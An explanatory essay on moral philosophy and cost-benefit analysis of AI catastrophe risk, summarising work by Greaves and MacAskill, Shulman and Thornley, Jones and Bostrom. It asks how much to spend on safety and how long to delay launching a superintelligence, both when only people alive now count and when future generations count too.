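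In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen considers how the non-identity problem affects the move from what is best to what we ought to do. The problem arises because our choices change who will exist. Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who will exist, yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. This answer works well against someone who ignores future people altogether, but less well for extinction, because there will be people in 2200 whichever climate policy we choose, whereas there may be none after a runaway AI. A person who accepts the procreation asymmetry can want to spare future people a ruined climate while denying any duty to make sure that they exist.

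We also have special duties to people alive now. A nurse owes her patients care even if her wages would do more good elsewhere, and a government owes its citizens clean water. Greaves and MacAskill leave open how much morality can demand, but think rich societies are far from the limit. One can agree that these societies should spend far more on preventing catastrophe without agreeing that this should come before caring for patients or providing clean water.

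### What if we count only people alive today?

The case for prevention may not depend on counting future generations. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $100 on AI safety saves an expected 0.008 lives among the eight billion people now alive, about a third as many as spending it on malaria nets. But this assumes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. At about 0.3%, the two would save the same number of lives, and at 5%, AI safety would save 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as nets. The estimates at these higher chances assume that a billion dollars would still remove one hundredth of the risk.

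In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts what citizens would pay to lower their own risk of death. They think a democracy should not base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by voters who never agreed to them. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and suppose that these would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

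If such a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, the measures would save 330,000 of them in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies commonly value a life saved at around $10 million, so the measures would be worth about eight times their cost, even without counting foreigners or future people. This conclusion depends on the measures reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a figure nobody can measure.

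The method also fails to justify some measures, such as a refuge where a few thousand people could outlive a catastrophe and rebuild, because they would save too few present lives for their cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that citizens might willingly pay a modest amount for the sake of future generations, and that this money could fund such measures. They expect this policy to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one would.

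In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on AI risk can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. If people value their lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. The right amount to spend on AI risk depends heavily on how much risk the money would remove.

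### When AI also brings benefits

So far prevention has cost only money. It may also mean giving up some of what AI could do for us. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run it for *T* years and then switch it off for good. He assumes that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, society should choose *T* to maximise

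*e*^(–0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

The calculation multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of a year of life. Each additional year of AI adds 0.1 to that value but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until the value reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain. This takes forty years. By then, survivors would be about 55 times as rich, but there is a 33% chance that the AI has killed everyone.

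This result depends on how much people gain from becoming very rich. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, so that no amount of money can raise the value of a year of life from 6 to more than 7, the best time to stop is after about four and a half years, when the risk has reached only 4%. Most people would probably refuse a one in three chance of death in return for a fortune, which makes this second assumption more plausible. But as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work, people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces ordinary mortality. Extra decades of healthy life might not lose value the way extra possessions do.

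Bostrom's own paper concentrates on this possibility. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. For the purposes of the paper he considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the AI kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

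(1 – *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is easy to misread because it compares only average years of life. A 90% risk passes this test, since a tenth of 1,400 years is 140, which is more than the 40 years people have left, but nine times out of ten everybody would lose those 40 years. Bostrom agrees that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and in some of his models extra years count for less as a life gets longer. But the caution in those models is mild enough that a person with 40 years left would still toss a coin between immediate death and 103 years.

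The result also changes if people care less about the distant future. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, and with his two mortality rates, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years of life now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72%.

### How long should we wait?

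A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after researchers have made AI safer. In Bostrom's models, waiting is worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls fast enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly and there is little point in waiting if it hardly improves. Unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

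He expects safety work to go fastest just after a very capable system is built, because researchers can then study the actual system. He therefore often recommends developing AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. The pause should last longer if tests keep finding problems. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing first, a much longer wait would also be acceptable.

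The models probably exaggerate the cost of a short delay. They spread an average of 40 remaining years evenly, so that one person in forty dies each year, or 2.5%. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the population. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. Counting only people's chance of living to enjoy a safe superintelligence, we get

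launch now: 0.80

wait a year, with 2.5% dying: 0.975 × 0.82 = 0.7995

wait a year, with 0.8% dying: 0.992 × 0.82 = 0.813

Launching now is slightly better with the model's death rate, but waiting is better with the actual one. Someone who counts only living people can therefore support a longer pause than these models imply, at least while the risk is falling.

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. A woman of eighty-five with heart failure may have no other hope of living to ninety-five, while a healthy boy of ten can wait thirty years and lose little. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But many of them have grandchildren who would share the risk, and nobody has asked either group whether it accepts that risk.

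Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says, though, that his analysis implies no particular policy. In the forum version, he adds that he had planned to examine the question from an impersonal point of view too, but left this out to avoid making the text longer. From that point of view, the answer could be very different. If humanity's future could last a billion years, then on the total view, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years.

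### When we don't know whose lives count

Many people are unsure whether to count only the living or everyone who might ever live, and the two views can lead to opposite conclusions about delay. Suppose we can launch a superintelligence today with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait a hundred years and launch it with a 5% risk. On Bostrom's figures, launching today gives the eight billion people now alive about 8.6 trillion more expected years of life than waiting. If we count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, each living a hundred years, waiting gives 7,500 trillion more expected years than launching today.

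If we weight the two theories by their probability, a person who is 99% sure that only living people count should still wait, because 1% of 7,500 trillion is 75 trillion, far more than 8.6 trillion. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord showed that this method tends to favour the total view and similar theories when populations are large enough, even for people who think those theories are probably false. This looks like the problem of tiny probabilities, with theories in place of events. The method also requires comparing the theories' units, which remains difficult.

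Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and the members bargain. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper suggests that the view counting only existing people may be one caucus in such a parliament. Its members would refuse to wait a hundred years, since hardly anyone now alive would live to see the launch. They could accept a two-year pause, during which about 1.5% of people would die, and might even want it if the risk was falling quickly. With only 1% of the seats, members who hold the total view could not impose a century's delay, but they could ask for a somewhat longer pause in exchange for giving way on matters they care less about.
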